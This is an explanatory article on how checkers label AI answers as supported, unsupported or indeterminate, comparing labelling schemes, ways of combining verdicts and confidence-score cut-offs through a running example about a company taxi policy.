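# Labelling AI answers as supported, unsupported or indeterminate

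## What supported, unsupported and indeterminate mean

A support label records a checker's verdict on whether a body of evidence supports an AI answer, or one statement in it. *Supported* means that the evidence establishes the statement, *unsupported* means that the evidence does not warrant it, and *indeterminate* means that the checker declines to decide. The checker can be a person or a large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Often one model checks what another wrote. People use these labels because such models write true and false statements in the same fluent prose, so a reader cannot tell them apart by the wording.

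Each label applies to a *claim*, which is one statement that a checker can judge separately. "The museum opened in 1905 and is free on Sundays" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong. It is rarely obvious what should count as a single statement, as Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) observe in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*. *Evidence* is whatever the checker judges the claim against, such as a company document, a set of search results or a database. A *label scheme* is a fixed set of labels with rules for choosing among them.

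### Four claims about a taxi

Suppose a company's travel policy has one sentence on taxis: "The company reimburses taxis when no public transport runs." An employee asks an AI assistant about taking a taxi home, and the answer contains four claims.

"The company reimburses taxis when no public transport runs" repeats the policy. It is supported.

"The company always reimburses taxis" is unsupported because it goes further than the policy does. Whether the policy also *contradicts* it depends on how "when" is read. Most readers take "when" in a policy to mean "only when", which makes the two sentences conflict. On a strictly logical reading, the policy leaves open what happens at other times. This difference affects the label only if the scheme separates contradiction from mere lack of support, rather than using one label for everything the evidence fails to warrant.

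"The company will reimburse a taxi taken at 23:40" is indeterminate. The policy bears directly on the ride, but the answer depends on a timetable that nobody has supplied. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a paper on how models handle spatial facts, reserves the label "unknown" for such cases, where neither the claim nor its negation follows from the available facts. To justify the label, its dataset records the missing evidence, along with ways of filling the gap that would make the claim true and ways that would make it false. The company pays for the taxi if the last bus leaves at 23:10, for example, but not if a night bus runs until two. The claim is *assumption-dependent* because it follows from the policy if we assume that nothing runs at 23:40.

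Nothing in the policy corresponds to the claim "The limit is 60 euros". A timetable would not help the employee check it, and they may not know whether a document that would help exists. If the scheme has a label for missing evidence, a labeller can mark the claim indeterminate. With only two labels, the labeller has to mark it unsupported, the same label used for claims that the policy contradicts.

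The 23:40 case is harder to label than it looks, because almost every claim depends on some assumption. Sarkar and colleagues take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" and ask whether an animal sat on the mat. "Yes" needs the premise that a cat is an animal, but any sensible checker would still label it *supported*. The researchers concede, however, that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise. A labelling scheme therefore needs a rule about which premises a checker may supply, or the decision is left to each checker's preference.

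### True, supported, confident

It is easy to confuse whether a claim is true, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the model is confident in it. Truth depends on the world, support depends on how the claim relates to particular evidence, and confidence depends on the model.

In the taxi example, whether the policy supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true and how confident the model is. If the finance department set a limit of 60 euros in a memo that the assistant never saw, the claim about the limit is true, but the policy still does not support it. If the company stopped paying for taxis last month and nobody updated the policy, the claim that copies the policy word for word is supported but false. The model could be 95 per cent or 40 per cent confident in either claim.

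*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) gives a similar example using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. The question is when the baseball team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. The supported route runs from Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants and from the Giants to 2014. A model can also reach 2014 through the wrong team, in which case the answer is right but the reasoning is unsupported. If the search for evidence missed the link to the championship, a correct route looks unsupported.

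They use this to derive a limit on every checker. Two worlds can produce the same evidence but differ on a fact that the evidence leaves out. A hard rule that looks only at the evidence must give the same verdict in both, so it cannot accept every true claim that is unrecorded and also reject every false claim that lacks support. For example, a company with a 60-euro limit in an unseen memo and a company with no limit can have identical travel policies. A checker cannot tell them apart from the policy alone, but it could if it fetched the memo, because that would change the evidence.

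A *confidence score* is a number for how likely an answer or claim is to be correct. It does not show that the claim is supported. *Knowledization* (2026), a proposal for controlling claims one at a time, points out that a score does not identify which source supports the claim, and that an available source may not support it. A score can also measure confidence in the verdict rather than in the claim. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models as graders, one task is to judge whether a claim follows from a passage, with the labels supported, contradicted and unknown. Another is to judge whether a reply agrees with a trusted reference, with the labels correct, incorrect and no answer. The prompts for the language-model graders also request a probability for each allowed label, which measures confidence in the verdict. A checker can be 95 per cent sure that the policy does not settle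 the limit, but this does not mean it is 95 per cent sure what the limit is.

Some schemes deliberately combine the questions. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a format for recording how an AI output relates to its evidence, separates a model's declared confidence from what it calls grounded confidence, and records the gap between them. Yet a claim can be labelled "probable" either for having a modest evidence score and modest declared confidence, or for reaching a threshold of grounded confidence alone, and the label doesn't show which. *Grounded* normally means traceable to identified evidence. Some authors use it as a synonym of *supported*, but it should not be taken to mean *true*.

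### From sentence pairs to AI answers

The three-way scheme comes from natural language inference, a long-standing task in language processing. The system receives two short texts, which contain everything it needs, and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to fact-checking. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering many of them. Other annotators then labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and selected the sentences that justified each Supported or Refuted verdict. The major change was that they had to find the relevant passage themselves, which alters the meaning of the third label. While "neutral" describes how two sentences relate, NotEnoughInfo describes the outcome of a search. By definition, it applied when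 no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim. In practice, the annotators worked from the opening sections of pages and were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, so they often had to apply the label after a much less thorough search than its definition demands.

Thorne and colleagues also had to decide how to treat unstated premises. They told annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo when the claim was that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence was "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", because people may hold two citizenships and annotators should not rely on their own knowledge of the world. Elsewhere in the same paper, though, they treat "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as enough to refute the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island. That verdict needs the premise that an island in Hawaii is not also in Fiji,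 which is much safer than assuming single citizenship but is also missing from the evidence. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but careful people with the same instructions still chose different labels for many claims.

Later work applied the labels to text written by models, but did not always keep all three. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking factual consistency, merged FEVER's three labels into two, counting supported claims as consistent and both refuted and NotEnoughInfo claims as inconsistent. AttrScore, which checks statements against their cited sources, has three labels, which Sarkar and colleagues list as attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory. An extrapolatory statement goes beyond the source without contradicting it.

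FActScore (2023) breaks a long answer into small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. Sarkar and colleagues list its labels as supported, not supported and irrelevant, while Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, describe it as binary. If it is binary, a claim that Wikipedia contradicts gets the same label as one that Wikipedia doesn't cover. VeriScore (2024) uses three labels, and its faster successor, VeriFastScore (2025), uses two.

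### Where schemes disagree: silence

Saeed and Razniewski had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, and another model checked claims from samples of them. A claim counted as "refuted" only if the evidence positively stated something incompatible with it. If the evidence did not mention something, every claim about it was "insufficient". In articles by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 per cent of claims were supported, 1.2 per cent refuted and 30.5 per cent insufficient. With only two labels, the result would be 68 per cent supported and 32 per cent not supported, and readers could not tell that the evidence contradicted very few of the claims in the second group.

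Even with a strict rule, it is hard to distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't mention it. A human annotator who reviewed 33 of the model's "refuted" verdicts on Wikipedia evidence agreed with about 82 per cent of them, the lowest rate for any of the three labels. The disagreements were typically about this distinction.

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* Their system, ProClaim, searches the scientific literature and labels a claim REFUTE either when papers contradict it or when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. It uses UNCERTAIN when the relevant evidence is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting. They put the burden of proof on the scientific claim, which starts out unaccepted, much as a statistician keeps the null hypothesis until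 the data give reason to reject it. REFUTE therefore means that the literature gives no warrant for accepting the claim, and they say explicitly that it does not mean the claim is false.

The rule is defensible where someone would have published the finding if it existed, but it depends on the search being thorough. When Ai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only five retrieved abstracts per claim, its verdicts matched the expert databases on 52.2 per cent of 406 molecular-biology claims. They attributed part of the disagreement to too many REFUTE verdicts, based on searches too shallow for a lack of evidence to mean much.

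Li and Song give each situation its own status. "Contradicted" requires reliable counter-evidence, while "unsupported" means there is neither adequate support nor reliable counter-evidence, so the claim may still be true. They add "out of schema" for claims that the knowledge graph cannot express. In their account, how much an omission should count against a claim depends on how complete the evidence is. That seems right for the taxi too. If a full expenses manual mentions no limit, that is some reason to think there is none, but a single sentence copied from the manual gives hardly any reason to think so.

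The table applies each scheme's definitions to the same situations.

| Scheme | Evidence contradicts the claim | Evidence bears on the claim but does not settle it (the 23:40 taxi) | Evidence has nothing on the claim (the 60-euro limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo |
| *TRUE* | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Saeed and Razniewski | refuted | insufficient | insufficient |
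| Ai and colleagues | REFUTE | UNCERTAIN | REFUTE, after a thorough search |
| Li and Song | contradicted | unsupported | unsupported |
| *JEV-as-a-Judge* | contradicted | unknown | unknown |

A claim that the evidence does not address is labelled "unsupported" in one scheme, "insufficient" in another and "REFUTE" in a third. Percentages from different schemes are therefore not comparable unless the reader knows how each scheme labels such claims.

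### Calibration, abstention, coverage and reliance

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correctness. If a model gives 80 per cent confidence to a hundred claims and about eighty are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. The same idea applies to labels. If a company tells users that claims labelled "supported" are almost always right, one can check this by counting how often they are.

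*Abstention* is giving no answer to the question as asked, for example by replying "I don't know". It differs from an indeterminate label. An assistant that answers "60 euros" and marks the claim indeterminate has still given the employee the figure, which it would not have done by abstaining. The terms can overlap when the question is itself "does the evidence support this claim?", so Ai and colleagues count UNCERTAIN as an abstention.

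*Selective answering* means answering only when a set rule is met, such as a minimum confidence score, and abstaining otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. Eighty-five claims from nuclear physics in the ProClaim tests show why coverage belongs next to accuracy. Working from memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 95 per cent of them and was right on practically all of the handful it did judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 7 per cent and matched the databases on 31 per cent of the whole set. Which did better depends on what a wrong verdict costs. (The word has other uses: for Saeed and Razniewski, coverage is the share of subjects on which Wikipedia has an article.)

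*Reliance* is how far a person adopts or acts on a system's output, and *overreliance* is doing so when the output is wrong. If the employee takes a 55-euro taxi because the assistant said the limit was 60, that is reliance. If the limit is actually 40, it is also overreliance, however the claim was labelled.

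## The case for a separate verdict when evidence is missing

In the taxi example, the assistant told the employee that the limit was 60 euros, a figure the travel policy neither states nor rules out. A checker with only two labels must either reject the claim or pass it. If it rejects the claim, the employee concludes that the assistant got the limit wrong, which nobody has established. If it passes the claim, the employee may spend 55 euros relying on a figure that no document backs. With a third verdict, the checker can avoid both mistakes by reporting that the evidence is missing.

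The two problems also need different remedies. A contradicted claim needs correcting, often using the same evidence that contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't cover a claim, someone has to find another document or call the finance department. An employee who sees the same label in both cases can't tell which to do.

The choice matters just as much when researchers use labels to measure how reliable a model is. Saeed and Razniewski required their checking model to label an encyclopedia claim "insufficient" whenever the evidence didn't mention it. They argue that without this rule, a checker treats missing evidence as refutation and overstates the rate of false claims.

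In their Wikipedia sample, a checker that counted every gap as an error would raise the false-claim rate from 1.2 to 31.7 per cent. Leaving the gaps out of the calculation gives the opposite impression, because Wikipedia supported 97.1 per cent of the claims it could settle in the average article. A real checker without the rule would probably mistake only some of the gaps for refutations, but mistaking one in twenty would still more than double the false-claim rate, from 1.2 to 2.7 per cent.

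The third label also changes the conclusion about obscure subjects. The encyclopedia grew by following links outwards from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, so the number of links from that article is a rough guide to obscurity. Wikipedia supported 84.6 per cent of claims in articles two links away and 56.0 per cent in articles six links away. With two labels, the share of failed claims would rise from about 15 to 44 per cent, which would suggest that the model makes up far more about obscure subjects. With three labels, the refuted share stays at about 1 per cent, and the whole increase is in claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes.

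Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about these subjects, and that the evaluation can't measure its knowledge of them. This goes further than their labels justify. Wikipedia has so little about an obscure person that an invented detail is unlikely to contradict it. The rule stops a checker from counting missing evidence as an error, but it gives no reason to count it as a sign of hidden knowledge.

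### Splitting the answer and finding evidence

A labelling system splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence, judges each claim and combines the verdicts. Missing evidence can distort the result at every step.

Saeed and Razniewski used gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to extract up to ten claims from each article. Each claim had to state one fact and name its subject, so that the checker could understand it without the article. The model had to skip opinions, hedged language and vague statements. This makes the claims easier to judge, but the percentages describe only the firm factual statements in an article.

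*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models back up clinical claims with quotations. It splits answers more coarsely, using a program to cut them into sentences and a model to keep the sentences that contain at least one checkable clinical claim. Since one sentence may state several facts, the scheme needs a label for sentences that the evidence supports only in part. The four verdicts are fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted.

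The next step is to find evidence. Saeed and Razniewski fetched the full Wikipedia article on each subject. They also checked separately against the web, accepting full pages only from sites with a quality score of at least 60 out of 100 and excluding social networks, AI answer engines and Wikipedia.

Of the 1,000 subjects in the random sample, 433 had no Wikipedia article, and Saeed and Razniewski left them out of the Wikipedia percentages. Counting every claim about those subjects as insufficient would raise the insufficient share from 30.5 to about 61 per cent. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing articles with Wikipedia, but a reader who wants to know how much of the encyclopedia Wikipedia supports needs the larger figure.

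A gap may also arise because someone picked the wrong passage from the right document. Zhang and colleagues asked fourteen models 222 synthetic questions based on four guidelines about heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Another model, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, judged whether the quotations supported the claim. The researchers then looked for better quotations in the guideline sections that each model had read.

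The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of all the claims each one made.

| Model | Has a word-for-word quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
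| gpt-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

A strict two-way label would mark about 63 per cent of the claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as unsupported, although its quotations at least partly supported nearly all of its claims. A search of the text the model had already read found full support for 316 more claims, about three-quarters of those that had fallen short, so the model had quoted too little. A doctor who saw only the two-way label might wrongly conclude that the model invents most of its medical advice. The smaller models had a different problem, since gpt-4.1-mini often attached no quotation at all.

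A language model gave these verdicts on synthetic questions, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the size of the change is hard to dismiss. Claude Opus 5 trailed gpt-5.4 by 38.5 points before the search and by 7.6 points after it. Most of that difference came from how the models quoted.

### Judging a claim with two questions

In formal logic, a checker needs two queries to tell three verdicts apart. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate problems into formal statements and pass them to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together. To judge a claim, the model uses the solver to check whether the claim can be true alongside the premises, then whether its negation can.

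| Can the premises and the claim all be true? | Can the premises and the negation all be true? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The premises establish the claim |
| No | Yes | The premises contradict the claim |
| Yes | Yes | The premises leave the claim open |
| No | No | The premises contradict each other |

In one of their examples, the claim is that Tom will rent at a place called the Olive Garden. The premises are that the deposit there is at least one month's rent, which is 2,000 dollars, and that renting requires a deposit below 1,500 dollars. Before the training, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, checked only whether the premises were consistent with Tom *not* renting there. They were, so it concluded that the claim did not follow and answered "Uncertain". The trained version also checked whether the premises were consistent with him renting there. They were not, because no deposit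 can be both at least 2,000 dollars and below 1,500, so it correctly answered "False".

A checker with only two verdicts in effect tests either whether the evidence establishes a claim or whether the claim is compatible with the evidence. Under the first test, claims that the evidence neither establishes nor contradicts fail along with contradicted ones. Under the second, they pass along with established ones. Even a checker that applied its test perfectly would therefore count missing evidence as either an error or a success.

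The solver can also run out of time or reject a badly written program. Ganguly and colleagues separate these failures from open claims. A labelling system should do the same, because a checker crash is not evidence that the policy leaves the question open, and the employee may only need to try again.

Most checkers are language models that read ordinary prose without a solver, but their instructions can require something close to both tests. Besides their strict rule for "refuted", Saeed and Razniewski allowed "supported" only when the claim is stated in the evidence or follows directly from it. For each "refuted" verdict, the checker had to name the type of error, such as a wrong date or location.

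The checker still broke the rule at times, labelling a claim "refuted" and then explaining that the evidence did not mention it. A simple program looked for such explanations and changed 2.3 per cent of the original "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient". This catches only mistakes that are evident from the checker's explanation.

A solver only checks the formal statements it receives. In another of Ganguly and colleagues' examples, the premises imply that an animal called Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, and the claim is that Rockie is a turtle. The untrained model added the premises that rabbits and squirrels are not turtles, and answered "False". The dataset's answer is "Uncertain", because the problem states neither premise. Most people would accept the added premises, but the solver cannot determine which unstated assumptions a checker may add.

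Ganguly and colleagues accept that no automatic check can guarantee that a translation keeps the meaning of the original. But on 7,254 problems, training raised the small model's accuracy from 85.6 to 97.0 per cent, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts from 64.1 to 91.7 per cent. The problems included arithmetic and general knowledge as well as three-way verdicts, so these figures do not show how well the model recognises an open claim.

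### Combining the verdicts

An answer with several claims gets several verdicts, so a system that gives the whole answer one label needs a rule for combining them. Strong Kleene logic is the natural choice. Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* that its third value stands for a truth value that nobody has determined yet. The table shows how the logic combines the verdicts on two claims joined by "and".

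| | Supported | Indeterminate | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | Supported | Indeterminate | Contradicted |
| **Indeterminate** | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Contradicted |
| **Contradicted** | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

When an answer joins claims with "and", one contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted, and the answer is supported only if every claim is. With "or", one supported claim makes the whole answer supported, and the answer is contradicted only if every claim is. "Not" swaps supported and contradicted and leaves indeterminate unchanged. The table uses "contradicted" because, if the second label also covered missing evidence, one claim with no evidence either way would make a whole "and" answer fail.

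Suppose the assistant gives this answer: "The company reimburses taxis when no public transport runs. It will reimburse your taxi at 23:40. The limit is 60 euros." The policy supports the first claim, but the other two are indeterminate. Combining the three verdicts makes the whole answer indeterminate.

Suppose someone finds the timetable. If the last bus leaves at 23:10, the second claim becomes supported, but the answer stays indeterminate because the limit is still unknown. If a night bus runs until 02:00, and "when" in the policy means "only when", the second claim becomes contradicted. The whole answer is then contradicted too, even if someone later finds the memo about the limit.

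Other three-valued logics handle the last case differently. In the system of the Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar, one undetermined part makes the whole undetermined. The unknown limit would then hide the assistant's mistake about the ride, which is what the employee most needs to know.

*Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) uses Kleene's rule to compare digital policies on who may use data, and for what. In its example, a Bavarian library allows access to its German-language manuscripts from within Europe for non-commercial purposes. A French archive requests access from France, in French, for scientific research. The location is compatible with the policy. It is unknown whether the purpose is compatible, because the vocabulary that defines it doesn't specify whether scientific research is non-commercial. The language conflicts with the policy, so the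 whole request does too, whether or not scientific research is non-commercial.

One reason for choosing the rule was that new facts can resolve an unknown verdict but never reverse a definite one. This guarantee assumes the recorded facts are correct. A company can't rely on it if its travel policy may be out of date, since a newer document could turn a supported claim into a contradicted one.

Kleene's rule also can't account for connections between claims, because it combines only their verdicts. Given only the travel policy, "No public transport runs at 23:40" and "A night bus runs until two" are both indeterminate. An answer containing both contradicts itself, but the rule labels it indeterminate. Similarly, "The company will pay or it won't" is true whatever the timetable shows, but the rule labels it indeterminate. Running the two solver queries on each complete statement would give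 the right verdict. Mustafa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that location, purpose and language are independent, but claims in an AI answer often depend on each other.

A single label works poorly for long answers. Suppose that each claim has a 68.4 per cent chance of being supported and a 1.2 per cent chance of being refuted, as in the encyclopedia sample, and that the claims are independent. A ten-claim answer would then be supported about 2 per cent of the time, contradicted about 11 per cent and indeterminate about 86 per cent. Real claims are not independent, so these figures are rough, but the label for a long answer will still usually be "indeterminate". That gives the reader little help, so it makes more sense to label each claim.

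### How often each label is right

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still fail on the third label. *JEV-as-a-Judge* has models compare 150 replies with a trusted reference. Of these replies, 99 are labelled correct, 25 incorrect and 26 as giving no answer. A judge that never used the third label could still agree with 124 of the 150 labels, or 83 per cent. The study therefore also uses macro-F1, which scores each label separately and averages the scores, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

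The scientific claims in Ai and colleagues' dataset pose a different problem, because the correct label is always SUPPORT or REFUTE and an UNCERTAIN verdict can never match. The dataset therefore cannot show how often UNCERTAIN was the right verdict on the evidence a system had found. It does show what happens when systems avoid the label, most clearly for the 85 nuclear physics claims, 77 of which are true according to the expert database. These counts follow from the published percentages.

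| How Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the claims | Matched the database | UNCERTAIN | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4 | 81 | 0 |
| With five retrieved abstracts | 11 | 27 | 47 |
| With FIRE, which searches until the model reports enough confidence | 7 | 10 | 68 |
| With ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| With ProClaim, Ai and colleagues' own system | 44 | 31 | 10 |

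The first row understates how well the model does from memory, because Ai and colleagues removed claims that a model could answer correctly without searching. In the second row, the model had five abstracts and matched seven more verdicts, but it still got 47 wrong. Only eight of the 85 claims are false, so at least 39 of those mistakes must be true claims that the model rejected. By the same arithmetic, FIRE rejected at least 60 true claims.

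Ai and colleagues blame such mistakes on shallow searches, so ProClaim records the facts it finds and uses that record to choose its next search. A separate scorer rates how sufficient the record is, and the search stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. On the nuclear claims, ProClaim produced far more correct verdicts than the other methods, though it left 31 claims undecided.

The benefit is smaller when the literature covers a subject well. On 101 claims about interactions between proteins, OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose agent, matched 87 verdicts, left 4 uncertain and got 10 wrong. ProClaim matched 81, left 12 uncertain and got 8 wrong. ProClaim therefore made two fewer mistakes but gave six fewer correct verdicts, which is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least three times as much harm as a correct verdict does good.

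A judge can also be unsure when the evidence is adequate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* studies JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a verdict with a probability for each label. When JEV's confidence is low, the case goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a test that involved picking the better response in each of 1,610 pairs, JEV passed 31 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 per cent as much.

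The cheap judge fell behind mainly on problems where it had to work out the verdict, such as mathematics and code. A stronger judge can help with those, but not with the taxi limit, because the policy doesn't contain the figure. A label scheme should therefore use "indeterminate" only for gaps in the evidence and send cases where the judge is unsure to a stronger judge. If the same label covers both, the employee may go looking for a document that the assistant already has.

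### Disagreement about the middle label

The main objection to a third verdict is that people and models agree on it less than on the other two. If two careful checkers can't agree on whether a claim is indeterminate, the label may reflect the checker more than the evidence.

Ai and colleagues' results partly support the objection. OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from scientific papers, labelled 83 of the 85 nuclear claims UNCERTAIN, while FIRE did so for 10. Both used the same language model but searched differently, so they did not judge identical evidence. Still, a user who saw only the labels would get opposite impressions from the two systems of how much physicists know. Ganguly and colleagues similarly found that the model whose solutions they used for training often mixed up True, False and Uncertain on logic problems with those three possible answers.

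Saeed and Razniewski's check of their own judge suggests the opposite. A human expert agreed least often with its "refuted" verdicts, on both Wikipedia and web evidence. On Wikipedia evidence, the expert agreed with 93.9 per cent of "insufficient" verdicts, 87.9 per cent of "supported" verdicts and 81.8 per cent of "refuted" verdicts. On web evidence, the figures were 90.0, 93.3 and 70.0 per cent.

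This evidence is weaker than it looks. The expert saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether to agree, which probably raised agreement, and the check does not measure whether two people would agree. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Agreeing with 81.8 per cent of 33 "refuted" verdicts would mean agreeing on 27 claims, but the paper reports that the expert considered only 24 claims refuted in the whole sample. The results are too unreliable to justify rejecting the objection, though they show that the middle label need not be the worst.

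They also suggest that the label itself may not be the source of the trouble. When judges disagree, it is typically over whether the evidence contradicts a claim or is silent on it, and this lowers agreement on whichever label a judge chose. Merging "refuted" and "insufficient" would raise agreement, but it would do so because judges no longer had to distinguish contradiction from silence.

Merging "indeterminate" into "unsupported" does not help checkers separate claims that the evidence supports from claims that it almost supports. When checkers disagree about such a claim, a two-way scheme records the disagreement as "supported" against "unsupported" rather than "supported" against "indeterminate", which makes it look more serious than it is.

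Low agreement among checkers is a reason to define "indeterminate" more tightly. The guidelines could require checkers to quote the sentence that contradicts a claim before calling it refuted, and to record where they searched before calling it indeterminate. A second checker could then see whether the two disagree about the same evidence or found different evidence. These rules would make unjustified uses of the label easier to find, though they would not stop a model from choosing "unknown" simply because the prompt offers it.

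## The case for a confidence score with cut-offs

A checker can give each claim a probability of being true, and a fixed rule can turn that number into a label. The model then never chooses a label, so it can't choose "unknown" merely because the prompt offers it. On this view, a label is a coarse version of a probability. With a cut-off of 0.8, claims at 0.81 and 0.99 are both labelled "supported", though the first is nineteen times as likely to be false. A claim at 0.79 gets a different label from one at 0.81, though they are almost equally likely to be true. So the checker should produce the probability first, and the cut-offs should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

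With such a score, "supported" means only that the claim is probable enough to assert, not that the evidence establishes it. If nine companies in ten limit taxi fares to 60 euros, a checker that uses this fact could give the claim about the limit a score of 0.9 and label it supported, although the policy contains no limit. A designer can avoid this by having the checker estimate the probability that the evidence establishes the claim, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

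### From costs to cut-offs

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should abstain from making a decision. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the rule needs penalties for wrong decisions and for abstaining. The system should abstain whenever the expected penalty for deciding is higher than the penalty for abstaining.

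Suppose a wrong label carries a penalty of 10 and "indeterminate" carries a penalty of 2, perhaps because the employee then has to call the finance department. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. "Supported" is wrong only if the claim is false, so its expected penalty is 10 × (1 − *p*), which is 2 or less when *p* is at least 0.8. The expected penalty for "unsupported" is 10 × *p*, which is 2 or less when *p* is at most 0.2. When *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, "indeterminate" has the lowest expected penalty.

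In general, the lower cut-off is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for wrongly saying "unsupported". The upper cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for abstaining to the penalty for wrongly saying "supported". The table shows how the labels change with the penalties.

| Cost of a wrong "supported" | Cost of a wrong "unsupported" | Cost of "indeterminate" | "Unsupported" at or below | "Supported" at or above |
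|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row has no middle band because the penalty for abstaining is half the penalty for a mistake, so a coin toss between the two definite labels would do as well on average. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* therefore restricts the penalty for abstaining to between 0 and 0.5, where the penalty for a mistake is 1.

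The best argument for publishing the score is that the consequences of an error differ from person to person. An employee booking a 12-euro ride can accept a claim at 0.8, while one booking a 300-euro transfer may want 0.95. A label applies the same cut-off to both of them, and they usually don't know what consequences it was based on.

### Checking the scores against outcomes

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. Suppose a checker scores 1,000 claims, and someone then finds out which are true.

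| Score | Claims | True | Share true | Gap between score and share | Label with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Supported |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Supported |
| 0.60 | 150 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Indeterminate |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0 | Indeterminate |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 | 0.10 | 0 | Unsupported |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.055, so the scores are off by 5.5 points on average.

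The same check works for labels. Of the 600 claims labelled "supported", 510 are true, or 85 per cent. A company that promised at least 80 per cent would have kept its promise. But only 75 per cent of the 200 claims scored 0.85 are true. Labelling those claims "supported" produces 50 mistakes and a total penalty of 500, compared with 400 for labelling them "indeterminate".

*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate cut-offs for different classes. In the table, moving the upper cut-off above 0.85 would lower the total cost of the labels from 1,550 to 1,450. With only two labels, split at 0.5, the total would be 2,200. Most of the reduction therefore comes from having a middle label, even when the scores are somewhat wrong.

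Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Since 640 of the claims are true, a checker that gave every claim 0.64 would have a calibration error of zero, but it would label every claim "indeterminate", at a cost of 2,000. The *Brier score* reveals this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The constant score gets 0.23 and the scores in the table get 0.15.

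### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is their geometric mean, 0.6, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would give long answers low scores just for being long. A token's probability also depends on wording, since a model may divide its probability between "60 euros" and "sixty euros". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes a method that measures confidence in the claim more directly. It adds the word "True" after the answer and uses the probability that the model assigns to that word.

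Many commercial models don't provide their token probabilities, so people often just ask the model how confident it is. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, compared stated confidence with token probability for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The correlation between them was about 0.54. Changing the wording of the request or the scale of the score made little difference. They conclude that stated confidence is a workable substitute.

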